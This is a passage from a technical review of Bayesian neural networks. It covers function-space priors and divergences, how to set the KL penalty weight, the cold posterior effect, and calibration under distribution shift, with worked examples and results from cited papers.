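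The drawback of this solution is that the prior over functions is again the one that a network's weights imply. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) keeps the Gaussian process prior and changes the divergence instead. For Gaussian distributions, the regularised KL adds a small variance γ in every direction to both distributions before comparing them. This widens the line f(2) = 2·f(1) into a narrow band, to which the prior gives some probability.

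The regularised KL is finite, but it depends on γ. Suppose w is standard normal, and the Gaussian process has a variance of 1 at both inputs and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The regularised KL is then 1.25 nats at γ = 0.1, 2.36 at γ = 0.01 and 4.66 at γ = 0.0001, and it keeps growing as γ shrinks. The designer therefore has to choose another setting, γ, which affects the strength of the penalty.

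### Uncertainty-aware priors

A designer can also avoid the KL over functions by building the desired behaviour at the context points into the prior over weights. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) do this for hospital data in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*. The derivation has four steps:

1. Choose context points and a cost c(θ) that is high when a network with weights θ makes confident predictions there.
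2. Imagine a yes-or-no event, "this network is suitably uncertain", with probability e^{−c(θ)}.
3. Condition the ordinary prior on this event. By Bayes' rule, the new prior is proportional to e^{−c(θ)}·p(θ), so weights that give confident predictions at the context points become less probable.
4. Put the new prior into the KL term of the ELBO. It becomes KL(q(θ)‖p(θ)) + E_q[c(θ)] plus a constant. The constant is hard to compute but does not affect training.

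The resulting objective is the ordinary weight-space ELBO minus an expected penalty at the context points. The penalty is a weighted sum of squares and products of the logits there, with weights that depend on how similar the context points are according to a pre-trained network. It is zero when all the logits are zero, which gives every class the same probability.

For a single yes-or-no prediction with a small logit z, the KL divergence between the prediction and an even split is close to z²/8 in either direction, so a squared-logit penalty is nearly equivalent. At large logits the penalties differ, because the gradient of the squared logit keeps growing in proportion to z and the gradient of either KL does not.

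Lechuga López and colleagues trained a model on 4,485 examples to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using a chest X-ray and measurements from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Most context points were corrupted copies of these examples, with noise added to the measurements or their time order reversed, and with the X-rays blurred, flipped or inverted. The other 862 were patients whose X-ray and measurements had unusually dissimilar representations.

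The main score was selective AUROC. AUROC here is the chance that a random patient who died got a higher predicted risk than a random survivor, and the selective version averages it as the model withholds more and more of its uncertain predictions. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.819 and a selective AUROC of 0.659. The Bayesian networks differed only in their context points:

| Context points | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
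|---|---|---|
| None (standard weight prior) | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| Mismatched patients | 0.821 | 0.749 |
| The fifth of training examples with the highest loss | 0.821 | 0.790 |
| Corrupted copies | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Corrupted copies and mismatched patients | 0.835 | 0.857 |

The choice of context points made a large difference, and most of the gain came from simple corruption. The gain also depended on the type of data. With X-rays alone, selective AUROC did not improve (0.567, compared with 0.569 for the ordinary network).

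The ordinary network, however, had the lowest ECE, at 3.2%, compared with 4.3% for the new prior and 4.6% for the standard weight prior. The new prior also did not have the lowest ECE for predicting death over three months, six months or a year. All the test patients came from the same databases as the training patients, and Lechuga López and colleagues call for validation at other institutions. The experiment therefore shows that the new prior improved ranking among patients similar to those in the training data, but it includes no measurements outside the training region.

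### A penalty without a width target

Lee, Koo and Kim (2026) use the same algebra for regression in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*. A neural ODE is a network that outputs the rate of change of a system's state, and a numerical solver adds up these changes to produce a trajectory. A prior over whole trajectories is intractable because it would have to pass through the solver, so they put a Gaussian process prior on the rates of change at a fixed set of measurement points, typically 20 to 50.

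Their penalty is λ times the expected negative log density of the network's outputs at these points under the Gaussian process. It is always finite because it evaluates one density instead of comparing two distributions. As in step 3 above, it amounts to a modified prior over the weights.

However, this penalty does not encourage wide predictions. Suppose that the network's output at one measurement point has mean μ and standard deviation s, and the prior is standard normal. Up to constants, the two penalties are

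KL(model‖prior) = ½(s² + μ²) − ln s

expected −ln prior density = ½(s² + μ²)

The KL is lowest at s = 1, where the output is as uncertain as the prior. Without the −ln s term, the penalty is lowest at s = 0. The penalty then reduces the spread as well as moving the mean towards the prior's, so only the KL over weights keeps the output uncertain. Omitting the term matters less for a classifier, because logits of zero already give equal probabilities to all classes, which is the most uncertain prediction.

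Lee, Koo and Kim used a week of ship-tracking data from New York harbour. For each of 40 test trajectories, they fitted a new model to 10–20 minutes of positions and forecast the next 10 minutes. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in the table grades the whole predictive distribution, and lower is better:

| Model | Average error (km) | NLL | CRPS (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process rates of change | 4.44 | 29.46 | 4.57 |
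| Network, weight prior only | 3.03 | 18.90 | 1.51 |
| Penalty at typical ship states | 2.80 | 19.31 | 1.46 |
| Penalty mostly near turns and slowdowns | 2.66 | 18.96 | 1.41 |

The penalty reduced the average error, and points near manoeuvres worked better than points spread over typical states. It did not improve the NLL. The differences between the three networks are small compared with the variation between trajectories, which had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.0 km in average error. The forecasts were poor. The best model's predicted final position was off by 3.82 km on average, and a ship travelling at 12 knots covers only 3.7 km in ten minutes.

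These forecasts extend beyond the observed times, but the measurement points lie among states that ships commonly visit. The paper reports no interval coverage, so its claim of better calibration is based mainly on the CRPS, which also improves when the mean is more accurate.

### A divergence over a few coefficients

Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, avoid both the infinite KL and the sampled context points by changing how the model builds a function. Their prior can be anything that produces random functions, such as a simulator run with random settings. One posterior sample takes three steps:

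1. Draw a function g from the prior.
2. Draw new values u from a learned Gaussian distribution at a fixed set Z of M inputs, called inducing inputs.
3. Correct g so that it passes through the new values: f(x) = g(x) + K(x, Z)·K(Z, Z)⁻¹·[u − g(Z)].

K is the covariance between function values, estimated from many draws of the prior. Where the function value at an input is uncorrelated with the values at the inducing inputs, the correction is zero and f equals the prior draw g, so f reverts to the prior by construction.

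Suppose a model has one inducing input and a prior variance of 1, and training gives the function value at that input a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At an input with a correlation of 0.9 to the inducing input, the prediction has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45. At a correlation of 0.1, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.995.

The model's version of the prior follows the same three steps and changes only the distribution of the M numbers in u. The KL between the two M-dimensional Gaussians over u is therefore finite and easy to compute. In the example it is 3.81 nats, however many inputs one evaluates. The method is approximate because the model's version of the prior matches the original's mean and covariance, but not necessarily its full distribution.

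Ortega and colleagues tested extrapolation on simulated populations of predators and prey. Each model was given 80 noisy observations up to time 15 and forecast times 20 to 30. The prior consisted of simulations with random parameters. The two competing methods in the table build each function by combining 20 fixed prior draws.

| Method | Root mean squared error | NLL | Coverage of 90% intervals |
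|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone, ignoring the observations | 0.63 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Combination of prior draws | 0.50 | 11.32 | 72% |
| The same, with a more flexible posterior | 0.57 | 1.04 | 82% |
| Corrected prior draws | 0.32 | 0.51 | 90% |

Outside the training region, the new method halved the prior's error and kept its coverage. This is a strong result, but the test conditions were favourable because the trajectories came from the same simulator and parameter ranges as the prior.

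A second test forecast 24 hours of real electricity demand from the previous 24 hours. The prior was a set of 2,048 similar past records. The 90% intervals covered 86.5% of outcomes, against 26.3% for the simple combination of prior draws. A plain Gaussian calculation from the same records, with no training, covered 86.6%. Its error was slightly lower, but its NLL was worse (6.63 against 4.35). Much of the good calibration evidently comes from the prior.

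*Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of prior affects predictions away from the data. It also defines a prior over functions at sampled measurement points, but fits it with a set of networks instead of a KL term. Given two observations from a sine-like curve, a general Gaussian process prior gave wide predictions away from the data, while a prior made of simulated sinusoids gave narrow, accurate ones. A narrow prediction outside the training region is justified only if the prior is right, so the paper adds a Gaussian process to model the simulator's errors. Without it, the method did worse on a simulated pendulum.

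Ortega and colleagues also tested a real shift by training classifiers on sentence sentiment and evaluating them on sentences that people had written to fool an earlier model. The NLL was 0.934 for an ordinary classifier, 0.926 for the method of Sun and colleagues, 0.934 for that of Rudner and colleagues and 0.916 for the new method. A uniform forecast over the three classes would score 1.10. After temperature scaling on familiar data, the ECE was between 0.035 and 0.042 for all four, with the ordinary classifier at 0.035. Function-space inference helped little here, perhaps because the team replaced only the last layer of the classifier.

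On nine standard regression datasets with random test splits, the older function-space methods did not reliably beat weight-space inference. On Boston house prices, the NLL was 2.76 for mean-field inference over weights, 3.11 for the new method, 5.24 for Sun and colleagues' method and 11.32 for Rudner and colleagues' method. The networks had only two layers of ten units, so the ranking may differ for larger networks.

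The new method has no context points, but it still depends on where its inducing inputs are. Starting them at cluster centres of the training data gave the lowest error on eight of the nine datasets, while starting them on an even grid gave the best interval calibration on six. Training then moved the inducing inputs, so the test measures only the effect of their starting positions.

The prior mattered more in the regression tests, where Ortega and colleagues tuned it on the training data. Fixing it instead raised the NLL on the yacht dataset from 0.18 to 3.28. Tuning fits the prior to the training outputs, so the designer no longer fully controls the width to which predictions revert.

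## Setting the weight of the penalty

After choosing a prior, a designer still has to choose the penalty weight λ. The ELBO corresponds to λ = 1, but many published variational networks use a smaller weight, sometimes 100,000 times smaller. The effect of a smaller weight depends on the model, and for a Gaussian process one can calculate it exactly.

### The effect of λ in a Gaussian process

Variational inference with a weighted KL term minimizes

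E_q[ −ln L ] + λ · KL(q‖prior)

where L is the likelihood, the probability that a particular function or set of weights gives to all the training data. Writing out the KL term turns this into λ · KL(q‖q*) plus a constant, with

q* ∝ prior · L^(1/λ)

The sum is lowest when q equals q*, which statisticians call a tempered posterior. At λ = 1, q* is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. At λ = 10 each observation counts as a tenth of an observation, and at λ = 0.1 it counts as ten.

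Take a Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a covariance of e^(−d²/2) between the function values at two inputs a distance d apart. The data consist of one observation, y = 2 at x = 0, with a noise variance of 0.1. Raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power 1/λ multiplies its noise variance by λ, so the posterior at distance d from the observation has

mean = 2 · e^(−d²/2) / (1 + 0.1λ)

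variance = 1 − e^(−d²) / (1 + 0.1λ)

| λ | Mean at the observation | Variance at the observation | Variance at distance 1 | Variance at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

At distance 3 the variance equals the prior's for all three weights, because the covariance function has fallen to about 0.01 by that distance. The weight λ affects predictions at and near the observation, where a value of 10 pulls the prediction halfway back to the prior mean. Even a λ close to zero leaves a variance of 0.63 at distance 1. Too small a weight therefore makes this model fit its data too closely, but it does not make the model overconfident far from them.

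The weight matters less with more data. With 100 observations at x = 0 that average 2, the mean lies between 1.98 and 2.00 for all three weights. *Priors Matter* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning, cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictive performance when the sample is large and several other conditions hold.

### Weights that serve several inputs

In the Gaussian process, the function values at distance 0 and distance 3 are almost independent, but a neural network computes both from the same weights. The simplest case is f(x) = wx, with a standard normal prior on w and one observation, y = 2 at x = 1, with the same noise as before. The posterior variance of the prediction at x = 3 is 0.09 at λ = 0.1, 0.82 at λ = 1 and 4.50 at λ = 10, while the prior variance there is 9. One weight determines the prediction everywhere, so changing λ scales the uncertainty by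 the same factor far from the data as it does at the data.

An approximate posterior creates a similar link even where the exact posterior has none. In the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with 100 observations at (1, 1) and none at (1, −1), the standard deviations of the function value are:

| λ | Exact, at (1, 1) | Mean-field, at (1, 1) | Exact, at (1, −1) | Mean-field, at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
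| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.41 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The exact tempered posterior keeps its prior width at (1, −1) for every λ, as the Gaussian process does at distance 3. The mean-field approximation does not, and no single λ gives it the right width at both (1, −1) and the data. Setting λ = 0.5 gives it the ordinary Bayesian posterior's width of 0.10 at the data, but narrows its prediction at (1, −1), which was already ten times too narrow. At λ = 100 the prediction at (1, −1) is almost wide enough, but the prediction at the data is just as wide, and its mean has shrunk to two thirds of the observed average.

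If the model has d interchangeable weights instead of two, λ = 1/d corrects the width at the data, so a thousand such weights need λ = 0.001. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* shows that cooling the posterior can compensate for this kind of excess variance. But at least in the two-weight model, cooling makes the uncertainty away from the data worse.

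### Scaling with data, batches and width

A printed value of λ means little until one knows how the code adds up the loss. The ELBO sums the NLL over all N training examples, but most training code averages it. Dividing the whole objective by N gives

average NLL + (λ/N) · KL(q‖prior)

Adding the full KL term to an averaged loss sets λ = N. With 50,000 images, the whole training set then counts as a single image. For the same dataset, multiplying the KL term in an averaged loss by 10⁻⁵ gives λ = 0.5, a much larger weight than the multiplier suggests.

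For training on small batches, Huix and colleagues describe the usual loss, which goes back to a 2011 paper by Alex Graves. The data is split into B batches, and each batch loss is the summed NLL of its examples plus 1/B of the KL term. If the code averages the NLL within the batch instead, the KL term should again be divided by N, whatever the batch size. The two conventions are easy to mix up, and with 500 batches of 100 images, adding 1/500 of the KL term to an averaged NLL gives λ = 100.

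A penalty applied at chosen inputs does not fade as data accumulate, because the loss averages both the data term and the penalty term. With λ = 0.1, a KL(prior‖model) penalty has the same effect as adding 5,000 imaginary outcomes to a dataset of 50,000 real ones, or 50,000 to a dataset of 500,000. A designer who wants the penalty to fade like the KL term of the ELBO has to divide λ by N, the number of real outcomes.

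The KL over weights also grows with the size of the network, and at λ = 1 very wide mean-field networks end up ignoring their data. Huix and colleagues worked out how λ must change to prevent this. For a network with one hidden layer of M units, whose output is the average over the units, they set

λ = τ · N/M

where τ is a constant that the designer still has to choose. Dividing the objective by N then leaves

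average expected NLL + τ · (average KL per unit)

and the balance between the two terms no longer depends on N or M. With 50,000 examples and τ = 0.01, a network of 1,000 units gets λ = 0.5 and one of 100,000 units gets λ = 0.005. If λ does not follow this ratio, one term dominates in the limit, and the network either stays at its prior or overfits.

The drawback is that the result is no longer a Bayesian posterior in the usual sense. Each example counts 1/λ = M/(τN) times, so all N examples together count as M/τ examples whatever N is, and collecting more data does not narrow the posterior. Huix and colleagues advise care in reading its spread as Bayesian uncertainty.

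They then varied τ for a one-hidden-layer network on handwritten digits and for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. At small τ the networks were accurate and confident, with low NLL and low ECE. At intermediate τ confidence fell faster than accuracy, so the ECE rose. At large τ the posterior stayed close to the prior and the NLL was high, but the ECE was low again because confidence had fallen to match the poor accuracy. ECE alone is therefore a poor guide for choosing τ.

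Huix and colleagues also compared the entropy of the CIFAR-10 network's predictions on familiar images and on house numbers. Raising τ from a very small value increased the entropy on both, but more on the house numbers. At large τ, both entropies were close to the maximum. The paper shows these results only as histograms, without a detection score, but they suggest that the best τ for recognizing unfamiliar images is larger than the one with the lowest NLL on familiar ones.

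### Cold posteriors

The best-known evidence for small weights does not involve variational inference. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew networks from the posterior with a sampling method that adds noise to gradient descent. They varied a temperature T, which cools the likelihood and the prior together:

posterior at temperature T ∝ (L · prior)^(1/T)

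Cooling with T narrows the prior, whereas λ leaves it unchanged. The difference is largest far from the data, where predictions revert to the prior. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T. In the Gaussian process example, T = 0.1 therefore leaves every mean unchanged and divides every variance by ten. At distance 3, the variance falls to 0.10, whereas λ = 0.1 leaves it at 1.00.

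On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues averaged the predictions of 27 sampled ResNet-20 networks. At temperature T = 1, the correct Bayesian setting, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Below T = 0.1, accuracy and NLL improved markedly, and at T = 10⁻⁴ the averaged predictions were better than the single network's. ECE improved too. For a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Researchers call this improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect. The test images and reviews came from the same sources as the training data.

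Other teams had already been using small weights in variational networks. Wenzel and colleagues collected values from papers by Zhang and colleagues (2018), Osawa and colleagues (2019) and Ashukha and colleagues (2020):

| Paper | KL weight λ | Times each example counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1/2, 1/10 | 2, 10 |
| Osawa and colleagues | 1/5, 1/10 | 5, 10 |
| Ashukha and colleagues | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 100,000 |

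In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1. Among the papers that used sampling, one had a temperature below 1 because of a programming mistake, and the original code for another contained unintended cooling.

Wenzel and colleagues first looked for a cause in the sampling method. They generated data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, which guarantees that T = 1 is best on average, and their sampler found T = 1 best, in agreement with HMC. On real data, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. They then examined the prior by drawing ResNet-20 weights from a standard normal distribution. Each sampled network gave high probability to the same few classes for nearly every CIFAR-10 image, but the class probabilities averaged over 100 such networks were close to uniform.

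This finding matters for reversion because the weight prior's average, about 10% for each class, looks like a good output prior but comes from mixing networks that are each confident and barely respond to the image. The data have to overcome a strong prior preference for such functions, and lowering the temperature gives the data more weight. The effect remained at every prior variance tested. In plain fully connected networks, adding layers or units lowered the best temperature, as one would expect if the KL term grows with the number of weights.

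### Rival explanations

Data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image, was an early alternative to the prior as an explanation for the cold posterior effect. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reports an experiment in which the effect disappeared without augmentation. A simple implementation undercounts the evidence, because the network has to fit many versions of an image while the likelihood treats them as one observation. A λ below 1 compensates for this, which is why Osawa and colleagues chose weights of 1/5 and 1/10. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) uses theory and experiments to argue that cooling the likelihood alone is enough to correct the error.

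However, augmentation cannot be the only cause of the cold posterior effect. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models with a valid likelihood for augmented data, and the effect persisted. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci and Roth (2021) produced the effect separately through augmentation, a poor prior and dataset curation, and they expect no simple fix.

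Curation works much like augmentation. If the makers of a dataset keep an image only when several people agree on its label, each remaining label is stronger evidence than a single opinion. If five people agree, the likelihood should be roughly the usual one raised to the fifth power, which corresponds to λ = 1/5. Under this explanation, using a small λ is good Bayesian practice because it accounts for the agreement behind each label.

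Whether any λ below 1 can count as Bayesian has been a point of dispute. Wenzel and colleagues rejected a claim that a change of likelihood alone turns every cold posterior into an ordinary one. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it works if the prior changes too. For a classifier, the probabilities raised to the power 1/λ no longer add up to one, so one has to divide by their sum,

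Z(x, θ) = Σ_y p(y|x, θ)^(1/λ)

and multiply the prior by the same Z at every training input to leave the product unchanged. With two classes and λ = 0.5, Z is 0.50 for an even split and 0.98 for a prediction of 0.99 and 0.01. The cold posterior is therefore an ordinary posterior under a prior that favours confident predictions at the training inputs, by a factor of almost two for each image. With λ above 1 the factor favours uncertain predictions. So in classification, lowering λ rewards confidence at the training inputs, while label smoothing and the confidence penalty discourage it there.

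The same paper concludes that a cold posterior effect implies that the model is both misspecified and underfitting. Misspecification alone is not enough to produce the effect, since it can also make a Bayesian model overfit, and cooling would not help then.

The remaining explanation is the approximation. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets without augmentation. They tested each method with four families of prior over weights, from Gaussian to the very heavy-tailed Cauchy, and at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The choice of method made a large difference, while the prior family made little. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for two mean-field methods and much weaker for methods that train several networks at once and push them apart. The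 mean-field methods also had the weakest results even at their best temperatures.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect in earlier work with sampling methods. Both results can hold if a coarse approximation hides the influence of the prior. Cheng and colleagues selected the other training settings by validation accuracy, which may have favoured accurate classification over good uncertainty estimates. They also kept the parameters of each prior fixed, so the experiment did not test a carefully tuned prior.

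*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* cites very accurate HMC samples for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 that showed no cold posterior effect. Together with the mean-field results, this makes the approximation a likely cause of the effect in variational networks, and the two-weight model shows how this can happen. The approximation does not explain every case, however. *Priors Matter* found that lower temperatures went with better performance on a set of small video games, where an agent starts with little data and its exploration depends on its uncertainty.

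### Choosing λ in practice

Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then working on the prior family. In *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, Koermer and Klein (2025) measured how much tuning λ alone can help. They used two synthetic regression datasets, a cubic curve with one input and a quadratic surface with two. For each dataset, they trained 750 mean-field networks with different combinations of seven settings, including λ between 0.1 and 10.

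They scored each network by root mean squared error (RMSE) and by the interval score, for which lower is better. The interval score adds the width of the predicted interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. For a 90% interval, an outcome 0.5 beyond the edge costs as much as 10 units of extra width. Koermer and Klein then fitted a statistical model to the scores and calculated what share of their variation each setting explains, alone and together with its interactions:

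| Score | Inputs | λ alone | λ with interactions | Learning rate alone | Learning rate with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| RMSE | 2 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Interval score | 1 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Interval score | 2 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

λ alone explains at most 9% of the variation, and most of its influence depends on the other settings. The width of the prior is plausibly one of these, as Koermer and Klein point out, though their analysis does not separate pairs of settings. The penalty for moving a weight's mean is proportional to λ/s², where s is the prior's standard deviation. They varied s² from 0.1 to 10, so the same λ could penalize the same move a hundred times as heavily in one network as in another.

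On average, the smallest weight tested, λ = 0.1, gave the best scores on both datasets, so an even smaller value might have done better. The design may also favour small weights, because it included priors centred as far as 2 from zero, and a weaker penalty helps when the prior is badly placed. The test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs, so the interval score measured calibration only within that range.

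Simulation-based inference, in which a network learns from simulator runs which parameter values could have produced an observation, shows the trade-off more directly. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, trained mean-field networks for this task with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01. The prior over weights came from a Gaussian process centred on the prior over the simulator's parameters, so the average prediction was already calibrated before training. The main measure was coverage, the share of cases in which a region of stated probability contains the true parameters.

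With λ = 1, the regions were cautious or only slightly overconfident after as few as ten or so simulations, but they were less precise. These networks could need a few orders of magnitude more simulations than an ordinary network to give the true parameters as much probability. With λ = 0.01, the networks learned faster, but when trained on few simulations, their regions left out parameter values that were included when networks had more data. This is expected, because setting λ = 0.01 is like counting each simulation a hundred times. These networks were still less overconfident than ordinary ones.

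Delaunoy's rule of thumb is to raise λ when the predictions are overconfident and lower it when they are too vague. In an example from cosmology, the task was to infer two properties of the universe from simulated galaxies, with 1,800 simulations for training and 200 for testing. Each simulation took roughly 800 processor hours. The Bayesian network needed λ below 1 to predict reasonably well. At λ = 0.01 its regions were cautious, while a single ordinary network could be overconfident with little data. The rule requires test cases with known answers, which a simulator can supply but most applications outside the training region cannot.

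Evidential classifiers anneal λ, raising it gradually during training, but annealing does not determine what the final value should be. If the loss at that value is lower for a poor solution than for a good one, annealing cannot fix the problem. This happened in Trippe and Turner's networks, which lost units even when training started at the true weights.

A PAC-Bayes bound offers a way to choose λ without validation data. It is a guarantee on the test loss that holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, a prior chosen before seeing the data and a fixed λ, a standard version states that with probability at least 1 − δ

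test loss ≤ training loss + (λ/N) · [KL(q‖prior) + ln(1/δ)] + 1/(8λ)

where both losses are averages over q. The first two terms on the right match the usual weighted objective. The last one grows as λ shrinks, so it limits how far one can cool. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 500 nats, the best λ is 3.5 and the bound exceeds the training loss by 0.07. With a KL of 5,000 nats the best λ is 1.1 and the excess is 0.22. With a KL of 272,000 nats, one nat for every weight of a small image network, the excess is 1.65 and the guarantee is useless, because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. Choosing λ after seeing the data also makes the bound slightly looser. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* proposes a way to learn cold posteriors with tight guarantees.

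PAC-Bayes bounds and ordinary validation both assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so they are poorly suited to setting λ for predictions outside the training region. In the two-weight model, validation data at (1, 1) would favour a λ of about 0.5 over 1 for the mean-field network, but they would not show that the prediction at (1, −1) had become narrower. If the penalty is instead applied at separate inputs, few of which lie in the training region, a flexible network predicts nearly the same within that region for every λ, so validation data from there give almost no basis for choosing λ.

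Holding out whole clusters of the training data comes closer to the real task of predicting outside the training region. A designer can group the inputs, train on most of the groups and choose the λ with the lowest NLL on the rest. Willette and colleagues tested their penalty on this kind of split. It helped on the Energy data but made results worse on the Yacht data, where the ensemble already extrapolated well. So a λ chosen on one held-out cluster is right for a new region only if the network extrapolates about equally well in both.

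The right amount of caution can differ greatly between regions. For a ten-class classifier that would otherwise be certain of its answers, the best share of the uniform prior in the prediction is 0.1 if the network is right on 91% of the unfamiliar inputs, and 0.5 if it is right on 55%. Only labels from the new region can show which case applies, and a designer who has them can also train on them.

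## Calibration under distribution shift in variational models

In theory, a Bayesian network becomes less certain on unfamiliar inputs because weights that the data do not constrain keep their prior spread. Experiments on shifted data give mixed results, which depend on the kind of shift, how accurately the method approximates the posterior, and how many sampled networks contribute to each prediction.

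### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on images, text and online advertising records, then tested them on data increasingly different from the training set. The methods included an ordinary network, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten separately trained networks, and dropout left on at prediction time, which averages several random versions of one network. They also tested variational inference over all the weights and over the last layer alone.

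The variational network did best on handwritten digits. Rotating the digits or moving them sideways lowered every method's accuracy. The variational network had the lowest accuracy on unaltered test digits, but under strong shift it had the best Brier score by a wide margin. It also had the lowest confidence overall. On images of letters, which belong to none of the ten classes, most of the other methods still gave confident answers.

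Low confidence on all inputs could explain much of this result. Suppose, in a two-class problem, network A always gives its top class a probability of 0.98 and network B always gives its top class 0.85. On familiar data A is right 98% of the time and B 96%, so their NLLs are 0.10 and 0.23. Under a shift that lowers both accuracies to 60%, the NLLs are 1.58 and 0.86. B now has the lower NLL, although its confidence did not change. Mean-field inference often overestimates uncertainty near the training data, so it could produce a network like B.

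Ovadia and colleagues trained residual networks on photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. At mild strengths, all methods had similarly low ECE. At high strengths, ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy, while the ECE of temperature scaling rose sharply. Doubling the number of filters in a network did not help under medium or strong shift, so the ensembles' advantage did not come merely from having more parameters. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Ensembles are trained without a KL term, so their advantage comes from averaging networks that disagree.

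Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference over all the weights promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but hard to get working on ImageNet and in the LSTMs they used for text. The favourable evidence therefore came from small image models for several years.

### When accurate sampling does worse

The mean-field approximation may not be the only cause of the weak results, since a more accurate posterior can also handle shift poorly. Early in 2021, Pavel Izmailov and co-authors tested such a posterior by sampling ResNet-20 networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the sampled networks were over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network, but on the most heavily pixelated images their accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary one.

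In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on smaller networks and explained the failure. Their baseline was a single network with the most probable weights under the same prior, which amounts to training with weight decay. On digits with added fog or brightness, HMC samples from a convolutional network with one of the tested priors were no more accurate than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian ones were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones.

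The Bayesian networks did best on rotated, sheared, rescaled and moved digits. Ovadia and colleagues tested digits only under rotation and sideways movement, so they left out the kinds of shift that later proved most difficult. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 improved accuracy under some kinds of noise but reduced it under brightness shifts, with no significant improvement on average. All these results measure accuracy, not ECE or NLL.

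The explanation starts with pixels that never change in the training data:

1. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, which the network receives as zero.
2. The first layer multiplies each corner pixel by a weight. The product is zero whatever the weight is, so the weight has no effect on the likelihood.
3. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its exact posterior equals its prior.
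4. Fog turns the corner grey. Each sampled network now multiplies the grey value by a different random weight, which adds noise to its hidden units.
5. Ordinary training with weight decay drives the same weight to zero, so the ordinary network ignores the pixel.

The noise can be large. Suppose 100 border pixels change from 0 to 0.5 and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 1. Every hidden unit then receives noise with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) = 5. A ReLU unit that normally receives −1 for one digit and +1 for another is on only for the second. With the noise, it is on in 42% of the sampled networks for the first digit and 58% for the second, so it carries little information about which digit is in the image.

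A constant pixel is a special case of a linear dependency, a combination of inputs that has the same value throughout the training data. The model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with all its data at (1, 1) has one too, since x₁ − x₂ is always zero. In that model, the leftover prior spread usefully widened the prediction at (1, −1) without changing its mean, because random weights with mean zero average out in a linear model. In a network with hidden layers, the noise passes through ReLU units and does not average out, so the mean prediction changes as well.

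This weakens the claim that reversion to the prior is cautious, for two reasons. First, a network whose weights return to the prior can still be confident, as was each network that Wenzel and colleagues drew from a standard weight prior. Second, the average of the networks' predictions is cautious only if the networks disagree and there are enough of them. If each sampled network were certain of a random one of ten classes, confidence would be 1 for one network, about 0.27 for the average of ten, and close to 0.1 only for the average of a very large number.

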